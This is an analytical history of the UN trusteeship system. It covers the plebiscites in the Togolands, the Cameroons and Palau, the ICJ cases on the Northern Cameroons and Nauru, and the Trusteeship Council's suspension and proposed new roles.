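A vote is good evidence of what the people freely wished if the voting area was appropriate, the ballot offered the right options, campaigning was free and the count was accurate. Each condition is necessary, since even a perfect count cannot show support for an option that was not on the ballot. UN supervision was strongest on the count and gave some protection to campaigning. Governments settled the voting area and the options by bargaining and voting in New York, and most of the lasting disputes were about those two decisions.

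### British Togoland, 1956

In 1954 Britain told the Assembly that it could not keep governing its part of Togoland through the Gold Coast once that colony was independent. Britain thought the territory too small and poor to stand alone and favoured union with the Gold Coast, but suggested that the United Nations find out what the inhabitants wanted. The Assembly agreed and promised not to prejudge whether they would choose independence, union with French Togoland, union with the Gold Coast or some other status.

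The 1955 visiting mission proposed a narrower choice between integration with an independent Gold Coast and separation from it, with separation meaning continued trusteeship until the voters settled their future. People who wanted to join French Togoland and people who wanted a federation with the Gold Coast would therefore both have to vote for more trusteeship. Britain objected to the second option and wanted to ask only whether people wished to join the Gold Coast.

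**The dispute over the unit.** The mission also recommended counting the votes separately in four areas, each of which would normally follow its own majority. The areas were the Northern Section, the southern districts of Kpandu and Ho together, and two parts of the Buem/Krachi district in between. They were more or less ethnically distinct, according to Graphic Online's *The brouhaha over Togoland Plebiscite. The historical fact*. If a part of Buem/Krachi voted differently from the areas on both sides of it, however, it would have to go along with them, because nobody could run it as an isolated fragment.

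In the Fourth Committee, India proposed asking only about union with the Gold Coast and dropped the separate counts in the four areas. Liberia tried to restore both of the mission's ideas, the separation option and the separate counts. The committee restored the separation option by 20 votes to 17, with 16 abstentions, but narrowly rejected the separate counts by 15 to 13, with 24 abstentions, according to the United Nations digest. Britain had doubts about counting by area but had offered to accept it if most members wanted it.

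The vote took place on 9 May 1956. Of 194,230 registered voters, 160,587 (83 per cent) took part. The table groups the district results from the United Nations' *The Future of the Togolands* to match the mission's four areas as closely as possible.

| Area | Union with the Gold Coast | Separation | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Section (Mamprusi, Dagomba, Gonja) | 49,119 | 12,707 | 79% for union |
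| Buem/Krachi | 28,178 | 18,775 | 60% for union |
| Kpandu and Ho | 15,798 | 36,010 | 70% for separation |
| Whole territory | 93,095 | 67,492 | 58% for union |

The mission's rule would have kept Kpandu and Ho under trusteeship, but under the Assembly's rule they became part of Ghana, largely because of votes cast in the north. Britain pointed out that only two of the six districts had wanted separation and that they covered about a seventh of the territory's land area. However, those two districts had cast almost a third of the votes.

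Britain's practical argument was better. Kpandu and Ho alone would have made a very small trust territory on Ghana's border, which Britain thought would harm both its inhabitants and the new state. Separating the two districts would also have left a minority there, since nearly 16,000 of their people had voted for union. Still, the boundary that put northerners and southerners in one electorate came from an Anglo-French partition that the Ewe petitioners had been contesting since 1947. A vote could not settle whether that boundary was fair, because someone had to choose it before the vote.

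Some governments also complained that voters did not know what kind of union they were choosing. The Gold Coast had no agreed constitution for independence, so it was unclear whether Togoland would join a unitary state or have some autonomy. This also weakened the premise about the options offered to voters, because many people might have accepted a federation but not a unitary state.

The campaign and the count are less open to doubt. The commissioner, Eduardo Espinosa y Prieto of Mexico, reported complete freedom and impartiality. The campaign was lively, and *Reading, Writing and Rallies* (Skinner, 2007) studies its chants, songs and written propaganda. One member of the 1955 mission had worried about interference by parties based in the Gold Coast and wanted Togoland to have its own institutions before the vote. The other three thought setting these up first would only cause delay.

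The Assembly approved the union in December 1956 by 63 votes to none, with nine abstentions. The union remained disputed in south-east Ghana. According to Heise (2021), in 2017 the authorities arrested campaigners for a separate Western Togoland over T-shirts that called 9 May, the anniversary of the plebiscite, "OUR DAY".

### French Togoland's referendum and election

In French Togoland, the 1955 mission had suggested a choice between self-government within the French Union (the association of France and its overseas territories) and independence outside it. France prepared a vote that did not include independence. A law of June 1956 allowed it to give the territory a new constitution, called a statute, and then ask the inhabitants whether they accepted the statute or preferred to remain under trusteeship.

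France invited the Trusteeship Council to send observers to the referendum. Some members objected that they had not seen the draft statute, and that a vote to end a trusteeship should be arranged with the General Assembly, as in British Togoland. The United States would have preferred to include independence as an option, but was willing to send observers if this did not commit the United Nations to accepting the referendum or the statute. France adopted that condition, but the Council tied seven to seven in two votes and sent no observers.

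France held the referendum anyway on 28 October 1956, with a senior French official in charge. The official figures were 313,458 votes for the statute and 22,320 for continued trusteeship. The votes for the statute made up 93 per cent of the votes cast and represented almost 72 per cent of registered voters. France then asked the United Nations to end the trusteeship.

The Assembly did not agree, which University of Central Arkansas' *French Togoland (1946-1960)* attributes to the missing independence option, adding that several political groups had boycotted the vote. The Assembly's resolution of January 1957 was more diplomatic, calling the transfer of powers a very significant step and noting the large majority for the reforms, but saying that they needed further study. The Assembly sent a commission of six states to the territory and recommended a new legislature elected by universal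 suffrage.

On the official figures, the statute would have won easily even if every registered voter who stayed home had voted against it, so the boycott alone cannot explain the result. The limited choice is a more serious objection. Voters could choose only self-government under France or continued trusteeship, so those who wanted independence could not express that preference.

On 27 April 1958 the territory elected its new legislature under UN supervision. Voters chose among candidates and were not asked about the territory's status, but the Assembly had asked France to report what the new legislature wanted. The opposition, led by Sylvanus Olympio, won a little over two-thirds of the seats. The UN commissioner, Max Dorsinville of Haiti, said the result had caused general surprise, according to the record of the United Nations' *937th (Opening) Meeting* (1958). Olympio became prime minister,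 and by October he and the French government had agreed that the territory would become independent in 1960.

Dorsinville spoke of a remarkable change in public opinion, but it is at least as likely that many Togolese had already wanted independence in 1956 and could now vote for it. He also thought the mere presence of the UN mission had encouraged people to express themselves freely. Comparing the two votes cannot isolate that effect, because the choice, the participating parties and the supervision all changed at once. A share of seats also cannot be compared directly with a share of votes.

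France had already handed most internal powers to the existing Togolese government, which organised the 1958 election and lost it. Parties disputed the results in six constituencies, but the local administrative tribunal rejected all the appeals. Dorsinville acknowledged defects in the process, but the government's defeat makes it unlikely that it falsified the results.

### The British Cameroons, 1959 and 1961

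Nigeria and the French Cameroons were both due to become independent in 1960, which forced a decision about the future of the British Cameroons, the territory between them. Its northern part was administered as part of Nigeria's Northern Region, while the southern part had its own government and premier. In March 1959 the General Assembly decided that the two parts should vote separately.

The Northern Cameroons voted first, in November 1959, on whether to join Nigeria at once or decide its future later. Voters chose to wait, by 70,546 to 42,788, although most observers had expected them to join Nigeria. Only men could vote, and almost 88 per cent of those registered did so. The UN commissioner, Djalal Abdoh of Iran, called it the area's first secret ballot.

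In a statement published by the United Nations (1959), Abdoh said that one reason for the result seemed to be anger about local government. People wanted a real say in the councils that ran their affairs, including seats for those who did not belong to the ruling tribes. He had the impression that they wanted reform before trusteeship ended, but did not want trusteeship to last long. He added that nobody could know all the voters' motives. If he was right, many voters used a question about their country's future to protest against their local rulers because the ballot gave them no better way.

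Both parts of the British Cameroons voted in February 1961, and this time women in the north voted too. Each part had to choose between joining Nigeria and joining the Republic of Cameroon, the former French territory.

| Vote | For Nigeria | For the alternative | Alternative on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, November 1959 | 42,788 | 70,546 | Decide later |
| North, February 1961 | 146,296 | 97,659 | Join Cameroon |
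| South, February 1961 | 97,741 | 233,571 | Join Cameroon |

Voters in the north had chosen in 1959 to postpone a decision on joining Nigeria, and the 1961 ballot no longer gave them that option, so their vote to join was less of a reversal than it appears. The General Assembly endorsed both results in April 1961. The north joined Nigeria on 1 June and the south joined Cameroon on 1 October.

When the Fourth Committee debated the results of the 1961 votes, one speaker argued that the British Cameroons had to remain a single trust territory and that the names for its two halves were "geographically meaningless", according to a United Nations meeting record. The combined votes were 331,230 for Cameroon and 244,037 for Nigeria, so a single count would have taken the north into Cameroon, although most of its voters had chosen Nigeria.

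The Assembly treated the two parts of the Cameroons separately, whereas in Togoland it added the regions' votes together and overrode the results in Kpandu and Ho. There were practical grounds for this, since Britain had long governed the two parts of the Cameroons separately and each was big enough to join a neighbour without leaving a fragment behind. The Assembly also announced the separate votes in advance. But no general rule about who counts as a people explains both decisions, and in each case, whether votes were counted together or separately determined the outcome for part of the territory.

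The Republic of Cameroon also attacked the conduct of the northern vote. According to *Separate Opinion of Judge Wellington Koo*, it gave every Assembly member a pamphlet setting out its position at the end of March 1961. On 30 May it took Britain to the International Court. Britain replied that the Assembly had already considered and rejected the complaints. That was a fair point about who had authority to decide, but the Assembly's rejection was not independent evidence that the complaints were wrong, because its own commissioner had supervised the vote. The Court never ruled on how the vote was conducted.

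Neither half of the territory could vote for independence as a separate state. According to Njumbe's *The United Nations and Britain in the Independence Process*, southern politicians were divided over whether to integrate with Nigeria, reunite with Cameroon or become independent. In his view, the United Nations responded to their disagreement by imposing two options. Njumbe criticizes how the union with Cameroon turned out, but he now favors a federation rather than separation.

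There was a reasonable case for limiting the ballot to two options. With three, none might have won a majority, and the option with the most votes could have been one that most voters opposed. A second round between the two leading options would have solved that problem. Britain had also argued in Togoland that a small, poor territory could not manage alone, but the Assembly did not consistently treat size as an obstacle. In the same year as the Cameroons vote, it let Western Samoa, which had a small fraction of the Cameroons' population, vote on separate independence.

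The 1961 vote in Southern Cameroons offered only union with Nigeria or with Cameroon. It showed that 70 per cent of voters preferred Cameroon to Nigeria, but not whether a majority would have chosen independence. Voters also had to choose before they knew the terms of union. The southern premier, John Ngu Foncha, expected a loose federation in which his government would keep most of its powers. The General Assembly asked the governments to work out the arrangements only after the vote, and Cameroon abolished the federation in 1972. Abdoh, the UN plebiscite commissioner, was satisfied that people had voted freely and secretly. The grievances that followed do not prove that the count was unfair, but they are a reason to doubt that a fair count was enough.

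### Western Samoa and Ruanda-Urundi

On 9 May 1961, voters in Western Samoa answered two questions: whether they agreed with the constitution that a Samoan convention had adopted, and whether the country should become independent under it on 1 January 1962. About 86 per cent of the estimated eligible population voted. The constitution won 83 per cent of all ballots and independence 79 per cent; the rest were either against or invalid. Unlike voters in British Togoland and the Cameroons, Samoans could read the constitution before they voted on it.

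The main dispute was over who should vote. In elections to the legislature, only the *matai*, the heads of families, could vote in Samoan constituencies, and there was roughly one *matai* for every seven adults. Samoan leaders and New Zealand thought that the convention had already expressed the people's wishes. The Assembly insisted that all adult citizens be allowed to vote on independence, and the observers noticed a large turnout of women. The United Nations could not require universal suffrage after independence, and Samoa kept the *matai* vote for its legislature until 1990.

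There was little campaigning in Samoa because it had almost no political parties and its government, fearing accusations of influencing the result, did little at first to publicise the vote. Rifai found that some people did not understand the constitution or the questions. The choice of voting territory was also open to question, because only the New Zealand-administered part of the divided Samoan islands voted.

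In September 1961 the two halves of Ruanda-Urundi, Rwanda and Burundi, elected separate legislatures under the supervision of a UN commission. Rwandans also voted on their monarchy, and about four in five rejected it. The assumption that people could campaign freely was weakest here, because violence since 1959 had driven tens of thousands of Tutsi out of Rwanda and many of them could not take part. The Assembly had hoped that the territory would stay together, but neither half voted on whether to separate, and they became two states when the trusteeship ended on 1 July 1962.

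## How trusteeships ended and what became of the Council

A plebiscite or an election gave the General Assembly evidence of what people wanted, but ending a trusteeship required a separate legal act. The Charter has no article on termination. Articles 79, 83 and 85 cover only the approval of an agreement's terms and their later alteration or amendment. UN members therefore treated termination much like an amendment, requiring approval from the body that had approved the agreement and consent from the administering authority.

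### Who had to agree

Ending the trusteeship of any of the ten ordinary trust territories required a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. Nauru went through the usual steps. In November 1967 Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom asked for the trusteeship to end, and the Trusteeship Council recommended that the Assembly agree. After the Fourth Committee debated the recommendation, the Assembly resolved on 19 December, "in agreement with the Administering Authority", that the trusteeship agreement would cease to be in force when Nauru became independent on 31 January 1968.

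Somaliland's trusteeship agreement was due to expire automatically in December 1960, but the General Assembly still had to pass a resolution for the territory to become independent five months early.

The inhabitants were not a party to this decision, and neighbouring states had no formal say either. In May 1961 the Republic of Cameroon told Britain that the trusteeship over the British Cameroons could not end without its consent, because it was a "State directly concerned". Britain answered that the agreement was between itself and the United Nations, and that Cameroon had not been a state when they made it in 1946. Cameroon later dropped the argument.

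It is less clear whether the Assembly could have ended a trusteeship against the administering authority's will. In 1971 the International Court upheld the Assembly's decision to end South Africa's mandate without its consent, on the ground that South Africa had broken its obligations. The same reasoning might have applied to a serious breach of a trusteeship agreement, but the Assembly never tried to end a trusteeship that way.

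The Security Council decided whether to end the trusteeship of the Pacific Islands, the only strategic area. The Soviet Union could use its veto there to keep the trusteeship legally in force after the United States wanted it to end.

### The Northern Cameroons: no reopening of a termination

Cameroon tested whether a court would review a termination that the Assembly had approved. On 21 April 1961, over Cameroon's opposition, the Assembly endorsed the Northern Cameroons' choice to join Nigeria and ended the trusteeship there, effective 1 June. On 30 May, Cameroon applied to the International Court under Article 19 of the trusteeship agreement, which sent disputes between Britain and other UN members to the Court.

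Cameroon's main complaint was that Britain had governed the north as part of Nigeria. The Assembly had recommended separating the two administrations by October 1960. Cameroon said that Britain had not done so, and that this failure had led the territory to join Nigeria. But Cameroon asked only for a declaration that Britain had breached the agreement, not for the territory, compensation or the annulment of the plebiscite.

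Britain argued that Article 19 protected only what it had promised other UN members and their nationals, such as equal treatment in trade. It said it owed its duties towards the inhabitants to the United Nations, which had already dealt with the complaints.

In December 1963 the Court declined, by ten votes to five, to decide the merits. The judgment of the International Court of Justice (1963) rests on three main points:

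- The Assembly's resolution had "definitive legal effect". Nobody disputed that the agreement had ended, and a judgment could not revive it.
- The Assembly had ended the trusteeship, with Britain's assent. A finding that Britain had breached the agreement would not establish that the breach had changed the result of the vote.
- A judgment must be capable of having some practical consequence. A declaration about a treaty that was no longer in force, with no claim for compensation attached, would have none.

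One of the dissents, *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bustamante*, pointed out that both sides accepted that the agreement was still in force on the day Cameroon applied. The majority did not deny this, but answered that the Court did not always have to exercise jurisdiction when it had it.

The ruling was hard on objecting states. The trusteeship in the north ended 41 days after the Assembly's resolution, and the Court took two and a half years to reach its judgment, so no state could have obtained a ruling before the trusteeship ended. But a judgment for Cameroon would have cast doubt on the status of people who had by then been living in Nigeria for more than two years, without giving anyone a way to change that status.

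The judges declined to consider whether the Assembly had interpreted the agreement correctly. They also left room for a different kind of case, a claim for reparation. According to the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Northern Cameroons*, one might argue that such a claim would survive if the administering authority had broken the agreement and caused damage to another UN member or its nationals.

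### Nauru: claims that outlived the trusteeship

Nauru's claim was about phosphate, which three commissioners appointed by Australia, Britain and New Zealand had mined since the League mandate. The mining left the land unusable, and from 1965 the Nauru Local Government Council, which represented the islanders, argued that the three governments should restore it. In 1966 it cited an estimated cost of 91 million Australian dollars and proposed that the governments share this in proportion to the benefits they had received.

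UN bodies knew about the dispute but did not settle it. The 1965 visiting mission made no recommendation, saying that its members were not experts, and the Trusteeship Council only took note of its report. In 1966 the Assembly told the administering authority to take immediate steps to restore the island "irrespective of the cost involved". The following year Liberia asked the Council to declare that the three governments had to pay. The Council did not adopt Liberia's text and instead expressed an "earnest hope" that the two sides would find a solution.

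Responsibility for Nauru's mined land was still unsettled when the trusteeship ended. Hammer DeRoburt, the Nauruan head chief, told the Council in November 1967 that his people accepted responsibility for land mined from 1 July of that year, because they would now receive the net proceeds. They would continue to seek a just settlement for land mined earlier. He added that this was no reason to delay independence.

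Australia turned Nauru down in 1969 and again in 1984. Nauru accepted the International Court's general jurisdiction in January 1988, as Australia had done in 1975, and sued Australia in May 1989. Australia objected on several grounds to the Court hearing the case. The most important for the trusteeship system was its argument that the Assembly had ended the trusteeship without reserving any claim, and that this was "a complete discharge from all further responsibility".

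In *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992), the International Court of Justice rejected this argument by twelve votes to one. The judges reasoned that everyone involved in the 1967 decision knew that the two sides still disagreed about the mined land. The Assembly's resolution referred to its earlier demands for restoration and did not release the three governments. Nauru therefore kept whatever rights it had.

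The ruling was narrow. The judges repeated that a termination has definitive legal effect and remarked that one might question whether a former administering authority could be sued at all, but they avoided that wider question by relying on Nauru's particular circumstances. DeRoburt's statement in 1967 was therefore very valuable to his country. A territory that had kept quiet about a grievance to speed up its independence would have had a weaker case.

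Two differences from the Cameroons case help explain the opposite result. Nauru wanted reparation, so a judgment could have had a practical effect. The Assembly had broadly supported Nauru's complaints, whereas it had rejected Cameroon's.

Australia's other main objection was that it had governed Nauru jointly with Britain and New Zealand, neither of which was a party to the case. This objection came closer to succeeding, but the judges rejected it by nine votes to four, according to the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992). The administering authority had no legal personality separate from its three members, and Australia had always appointed the island's administrator.

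The Court never decided whether Australia had broken the trusteeship agreement, because the two governments settled in August 1993. Australia did not accept responsibility but agreed to pay 107 million Australian dollars, 57 million within about a year and the rest over twenty years. Britain and New Zealand later contributed 12 million each. The total was more than the 1966 estimate but worth much less, because prices had risen several times over since then.

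### Four futures for the Pacific Islands

The United States had governed the Pacific Islands as one territory, but the islands left trusteeship in four parts. The Northern Mariana Islands voted in 1975 to become a commonwealth under United States sovereignty. The Federated States of Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau each negotiated a Compact of Free Association. Under these compacts the three countries govern themselves and conduct their own foreign relations, while the United States provides money and controls defence.

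In May 1986 the Trusteeship Council noted that all four peoples had freely exercised their right to self-determination and declared that the United States had satisfactorily discharged its obligations. The Council considered it appropriate to end the trusteeship when all four agreements came into force. The Soviet Union voted against. According to *Trusteeship Council mission observes conditions in Palau*, the Marshallese compact took effect on 21 October 1986, and the agreements for Micronesia and the Northern Marianas took effect on 3 November.

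President Reagan then proclaimed that the trusteeship agreement no longer applied to these three. But only the Security Council could end the agreement, and the United States expected a Soviet veto. For four years, the United States treated the trusteeship as over in most of the territory, although the Security Council had not ended it. Other governments could therefore doubt whether the Marshall Islands and Micronesia were yet fully independent.

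On 22 December 1990, after relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had improved, the Security Council passed Resolution 683 by fourteen votes to one. The resolution determined that the objectives of the trusteeship agreement had been fully attained in the three territories and that its application to them "has terminated". This wording did not specify a date, so the United States did not have to concede that its 1986 proclamation had been premature. Cuba voted against the resolution because the Security Council had not heard people from the islands who opposed the decision. The Marshall Islands and Micronesia joined the United Nations in September 1991.

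### Palau's eight votes

Palau, with about 15,000 people, remained a trust territory until 1994 because its constitution made the compact unusually hard to approve. In 1979 some 92 per cent of voters supported a constitution that banned nuclear weapons, nuclear power plants and nuclear waste unless three-quarters of those voting in a referendum approved them. American negotiators objected to the ban. Voters rejected a revised text without it, then approved the original again in 1980.

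The United States wanted its warships and aircraft to be able to enter Palau without having to say whether they carried nuclear weapons. A majority supported the compact in every vote the government held, but support never reached 75 per cent.

| Vote on the compact | In favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | 62% | Below 75% |
| September 1984 | 67% | Below 75% |
| February 1986 | 72% | Below 75%, after a court ruling |
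| December 1986 | 66% | Below 75% |
| June 1987 | 68% | Below 75% |
| August 1987 | 73% | Invalid, after a court ruling |
| February 1990 | 61% | Below 75% |
| November 1993 | 68% | Approved under a new threshold |

After the February 1986 vote, President Lazarus Salii declared the compact approved. The new version banned storing or testing nuclear weapons in Palau, so he argued that a simple majority was now enough. In May, the Trusteeship Council counted Palau among the peoples that had freely chosen their future. Palau's Supreme Court later ruled that the vote had fallen short, because the compact still let in ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons.

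In August 1987 the government tried instead to amend the constitution. It held a referendum to set the nuclear clause aside for the compact, and then claimed approval of the compact itself by a simple majority. The government had put about 900 employees on unpaid leave that summer, and opponents of the compact faced arson and threats. In September gunmen killed the father of a lawyer who opposed it. A group of women withdrew their court challenge to the amendment, but revived it the next year and won because the government had not followed the constitution's procedure for amendments.

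The Trusteeship Council sent missions to observe several of the votes. It also sent a separate two-member mission, from France and Britain, to look into conditions in Palau and examine petitions. The Soviet Union opposed the separate mission, arguing that if the UN helped bring the compact into force, Palauans might feel pressure to accept it. This concern was reasonable, though the Soviet Union also had an obvious interest in keeping American forces out. By then, Britain, France and the United States could outvote it on every question, and China did not take part.

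In November 1992 about 62 per cent of voters approved an amendment that lowered the threshold for the compact to a simple majority. A year later, 68 per cent approved the compact itself.

It is fair to object that the authorities repeated the vote until they got the result they wanted, in a territory that depended on American money. Palauans had chosen the 75 per cent rule themselves, by a larger majority than ever supported the compact. Yet the rule also let just over a quarter of voters block what most people had supported for a decade. The 1992 amendment resolved this better than the 1987 one because it was adopted as the constitution required. The 1993 result is therefore reasonable evidence of what most Palauans were willing to accept, but weaker evidence of what they would have chosen without the nuclear dispute or the need for aid.

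Palau became independent on 1 October 1994, when the compact took effect. On 10 November the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 956, which declared that the trusteeship agreement no longer applied to Palau. Parker (2003), in *The Ultimate Intervention*, dates the termination to December, but that was when Palau joined the United Nations.

### Suspended but not abolished

In preparation, the Trusteeship Council had removed the duty to meet every year from its rules on 25 May 1994. It would instead meet when it or its president decided to, or at the request of the General Assembly, the Security Council or a majority of its own members. It suspended operations on 1 November, after Palau's independence but nine days before the Security Council formally ended the last trusteeship agreement.

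The Council is still legally a principal organ of the United Nations, and Chapters XII and XIII of the Charter remain in force. Its members are the five permanent members of the Security Council, who keep their seats even when there are no trust territories. It could in theory supervise a new one, since Article 77 still lets a state voluntarily place a colony under trusteeship. But Article 78 excludes territories that have become UN members, which rules out nearly every place where anyone might now propose trusteeship.

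The Council meets briefly about every two years to elect a president and a vice-president, and France and Britain alternate in the two posts. At its seventy-fourth session it elected both officers by acclamation and adopted its agenda, according to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council Elects President, Vice-President of Seventy-Fourth Session, Adopts Provisional Agenda*. Under Article 88, which once required annual reports, the United Nations digest now has only a two-sentence note that the Council had ceased operating and there were no decisions to record.

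### A new role or abolition

In 1994 the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, recommended abolishing the Council. Others wanted to keep it and give it something new to look after.

In the early 1990s, Malta proposed that the Council protect the global commons, the areas and resources that belong to no state. In 1995 the Commission on Global Governance, an independent group of public figures, recommended a similar role covering the environment and the global commons. Secretary-General Kofi Annan took up the idea in his 1997 reform programme, which mentioned the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. The General Assembly asked governments for their views on the Council's future but did not adopt the plan.

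**Failed states.** Parker, a former British intelligence officer and war crimes investigator, argued in 2003 for using the Council where governments had collapsed or territory was in dispute. He wrote that the United Nations was already running such places case by case through an overburdened Security Council and needed a proper framework. His argument had some force, since the UN had governed East Timor from 1999 to 2002, and was still governing Kosovo, without any body like the Trusteeship Council to supervise it. But Parker recognised that Article 78 and the principle of sovereign equality were obstacles. Many former colonies would also have seen renewed trusteeship as a return to colonial rule.

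By 2005 Annan had changed his mind and recommended deleting the Council from the Charter. World leaders agreed at that September's summit, declaring that "we should delete Chapter XIII". They did not then amend the Charter, which would need a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Governments had little reason to go through that process just to remove an inactive body, and many were more interested in using any Charter amendment to reform the Security Council.

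In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Secretary-General António Guterres invited governments to consider turning the Trusteeship Council into a forum that would act on behalf of future generations. It would include non-governmental participants and could advise on the global commons and long-term global risks. In September 2024 governments adopted a Pact for the Future and a Declaration on Future Generations, but neither gave the Council this role. The declaration took note of a separate proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations.

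Supporters of a new role can point out that the Council already exists and ranks alongside the Security Council in the Charter. But its membership is a serious drawback. Five powerful states, some of them among the largest users of the atmosphere and the oceans, would be an odd choice to guard them. Changing the membership would require amending the Charter, while the Assembly could create a new advisory body without an amendment.

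The old procedures would also be hard to apply to future generations or the atmosphere, since neither can send a petition or meet a visiting mission. *UN Trusteeship Council elects President and Vice President*, from UN News, describes the Council's future as under consideration within the wider reform of the United Nations. As of autumn 2026, governments had neither abolished the Council nor given it new work.

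### The Marshall Islands' request

The most concrete demand on the Council now comes from the Marshall Islands, a former trust territory. In 2025 its president, Hilda Heine, told the General Assembly that the United Nations should apologise for the nuclear tests of the trusteeship years, and mentioned the Council's December meeting, according to a United Nations summary. A letter from her government reached the Council the afternoon before it met, but the transcript in the United Nations' *Consejo de Administración Fiduciaria* (2025) does not describe its contents. The chairman, James Kariuki of Britain, proposed that the Council's officers consult the Marshallese delegation, and no member asked to speak.

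The Marshall Islands is in a weaker legal position than Nauru was. Nauru had never given up its claim, but the agreements that accompanied the Marshallese compact in 1986 settled all claims from the nuclear tests, "past, present and future", as the UN Human Rights Council (2022) noted. The United States provided 150 million dollars in the settlement. A tribunal in the Marshall Islands later assessed the damage at more than 2.3 billion dollars, and no claimant has been fully compensated because the money ran out, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). The United States had also withdrawn its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction by the time the compact took effect, so the Marshall Islands could not take its claim there as Nauru had.

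An apology from the Council would not reopen the settlement, and the United States has no veto there. PINA's *President Heine warns against seabed mining, calls for UN nuclear testing apology* (2026) reports that Heine repeated the request in September 2026. On 1 October the UN human rights office recommended that the international community consider, through the Trusteeship Council, how to acknowledge and apologise for the tests' effect on human rights. It also called on the United States to declassify its testing records and radiation data. The United States, which had left the Human Rights Council the year before, did not take part in the debate.

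## Whether supervision changed how territories were governed

All eleven trust territories became self-governing or joined another state, but so did most colonies outside the system. The Council's effect is the difference between what an administering authority did in a territory and what it would have done there without the Council. Nobody can observe how Tanganyika would have been governed without the Council, so every estimate needs a substitute for that missing case.

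The most natural comparison, with a neighbouring colony under the same power, cannot fully isolate the effect of supervision even in principle, because the two also differed in legal status. A trust territory's agreement denied the governing state sovereignty, and the UN Charter named self-government or independence as the goal. Any difference in how the two were governed may therefore be partly due to trust status itself rather than to the Council.

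Whether supervision made a difference also depends on which effect is considered. It could have changed the outcome of individual complaints, altered general policy, brought independence forward or improved the standing of local political movements. A government could reject every petition and still leave the territory sooner because the petitions attracted attention.

Most of the evidence suggests that individual complaints achieved little. The Meru did not get their farms back, the Marshallese won safeguards but could not stop the nuclear tests, and most of the letters from the French Cameroons were never examined individually. The best counterexample is the petition for nine Somali prisoners held without trial, whose case Italy's representative named as one reason for a new law on detention. Governments rarely admitted such influence, so some other petitions may have had effects that nobody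 acknowledged.

### Trust territories and neighbouring colonies

The table compares three trust territories with colonies governed by the same power. Some of the first elections were partly indirect or left out some districts.

| Territory | Status | First general election open to indigenous voters | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Guinea | Trust territory | 1964 | September 1975 |
| Papua | Australian possession | 1964 | September 1975 |
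| Tanganyika | Trust territory | 1958–59 | December 1961 |
| Uganda | British protectorate | 1958 | October 1962 |
| Kenya | British colony | 1957 | December 1963 |
| British Togoland | Trust territory | 1951 | March 1957, in Ghana |
| Gold Coast | British colony | 1951 | March 1957, as Ghana |

**New Guinea and Papua.** The dates are identical because Australia combined the two administrations in 1949, so the years before that are more informative. Australia had wanted to annex New Guinea, and its prime minister, Billy Hughes, privately described the mandate he got instead as a 999-year lease, according to Parker. Papua was never a mandate and had no international supervisor. Yet Australia treated Papuans better in some respects than the people of the mandated territory, according to *The United Nations and Colonial Development* (1950), which cites a study by the anthropologist Lucy Mair.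 New Guinea also had more plantations and gold mines, and League supervision evidently did not make up for the greater number of employers who wanted cheap labour.

Tanganyika, a trust territory, became independent ten months before Uganda and two years before Kenya, but any of several differences besides UN supervision could account for these gaps. Kenya had a powerful white settler population and was under a state of emergency from 1952 to 1960. In Uganda, the kingdom of Buganda resisted becoming part of a unitary state. Tanganyika had one nationalist party with no serious rival.

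Tanganyika did not have better schooling either. In 1960 its primary schools enrolled about a quarter of primary-age children, compared with nearly half in Kenya and Uganda. This is weak evidence against the Council, because Tanganyika started with serious disadvantages. In a talk published by South African History Online, Professor Ingham mentions its scattered population, difficult communications, very dry centre and heavy losses in the First World War.

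Britain governed British Togoland and the Gold Coast together, so they voted and became independent together. Comparing them therefore cannot show whether UN supervision affected that timing, but economists have used the old boundary between them to study schooling.

All these comparisons are also weakened by the fact that the colonies were under UN pressure too. From the late 1940s, a UN committee of eight colonial powers and eight other states examined the information that governments sent about ordinary colonies. *Defending Empire at the United Nations* describes the committee as developing into a de facto supervisory system. If UN scrutiny improved conditions in Kenya as well as Tanganyika, comparing the two would understate what the United Nations achieved.

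### What the schooling studies found

The most detailed quantitative evidence comes from Cogneau and Moradi's *Borders that Divide*, which uses the records of men who joined Britain's colonial army in the Gold Coast between 1908 and 1955. Every recruit had to sign a declaration, and Cogneau and Moradi counted a man as literate if he wrote his name instead of leaving a mark or thumbprint. They could locate the birthplaces of 11,940 men born between 1890 and 1930 in what are now Ghana and Togo.

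They then compared men born before 1914, who could have started school under German rule, with men born later, who could only have gone to school after Britain and France divided Togoland. They looked at British Togoland and at places within 50 kilometres of its borders. If the British and French sides would otherwise have changed in the same way, the difference between their changes measures the effect of British rather than French rule.

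In the southern part of this area, with 708 recruits, the share who could sign their names was as follows.

| Birthplace | Born 1890–1913 | Born 1914–1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Coast | 12.7% | 44.8% |
| British Togoland | 6.1% | 41.9% |
| French Togoland | 4.2% | 15.8% |

French Togoland fell behind British Togoland by about 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.4. In the north, where both powers restricted missionaries and there were few schools, the study found no significant difference.

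Recruits were not a random sample, since literate men from the French side may have found better jobs at home instead of joining a British army. To test this, Cogneau and Moradi left out men with skilled occupations and, separately, added Togolese volunteers from the French army in neighbouring Dahomey, and the gap remained in both cases. They also found no similar gap in height, which would probably have appeared if the British side had simply become much richer.

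Their main explanation is the supply of schools. Britain subsidised mission schools and let them teach in local languages. France imposed stricter rules and withdrew recognition from most mission schools in 1930 and 1931. Between 1925 and 1938, recognised mission schools in the southern border area fell from 51 to 22 on the French side and rose from 51 to 80 on the British side. The League of Nations was supervising both governments at the time but did not prevent this gap.

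The comparison between British Togoland and the Gold Coast is a more direct test of supervision's effect. Among the younger men, literacy was 2.9 points lower in British Togoland, with a standard error of 8.1, so the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from about 19 points in the Gold Coast's favour to 13 points in Togoland's. The study also found no significant divergence at the old boundary, and no important difference in a 1998 survey of men born between 1930 and 1979. Supervision thus gave Togolanders no detectable advantage over their unsupervised neighbours, though the army data are too imprecise to exclude a moderate one. Britain also applied largely the same school policy on both sides, so the comparison would not reveal any improvement that supervision brought to both.

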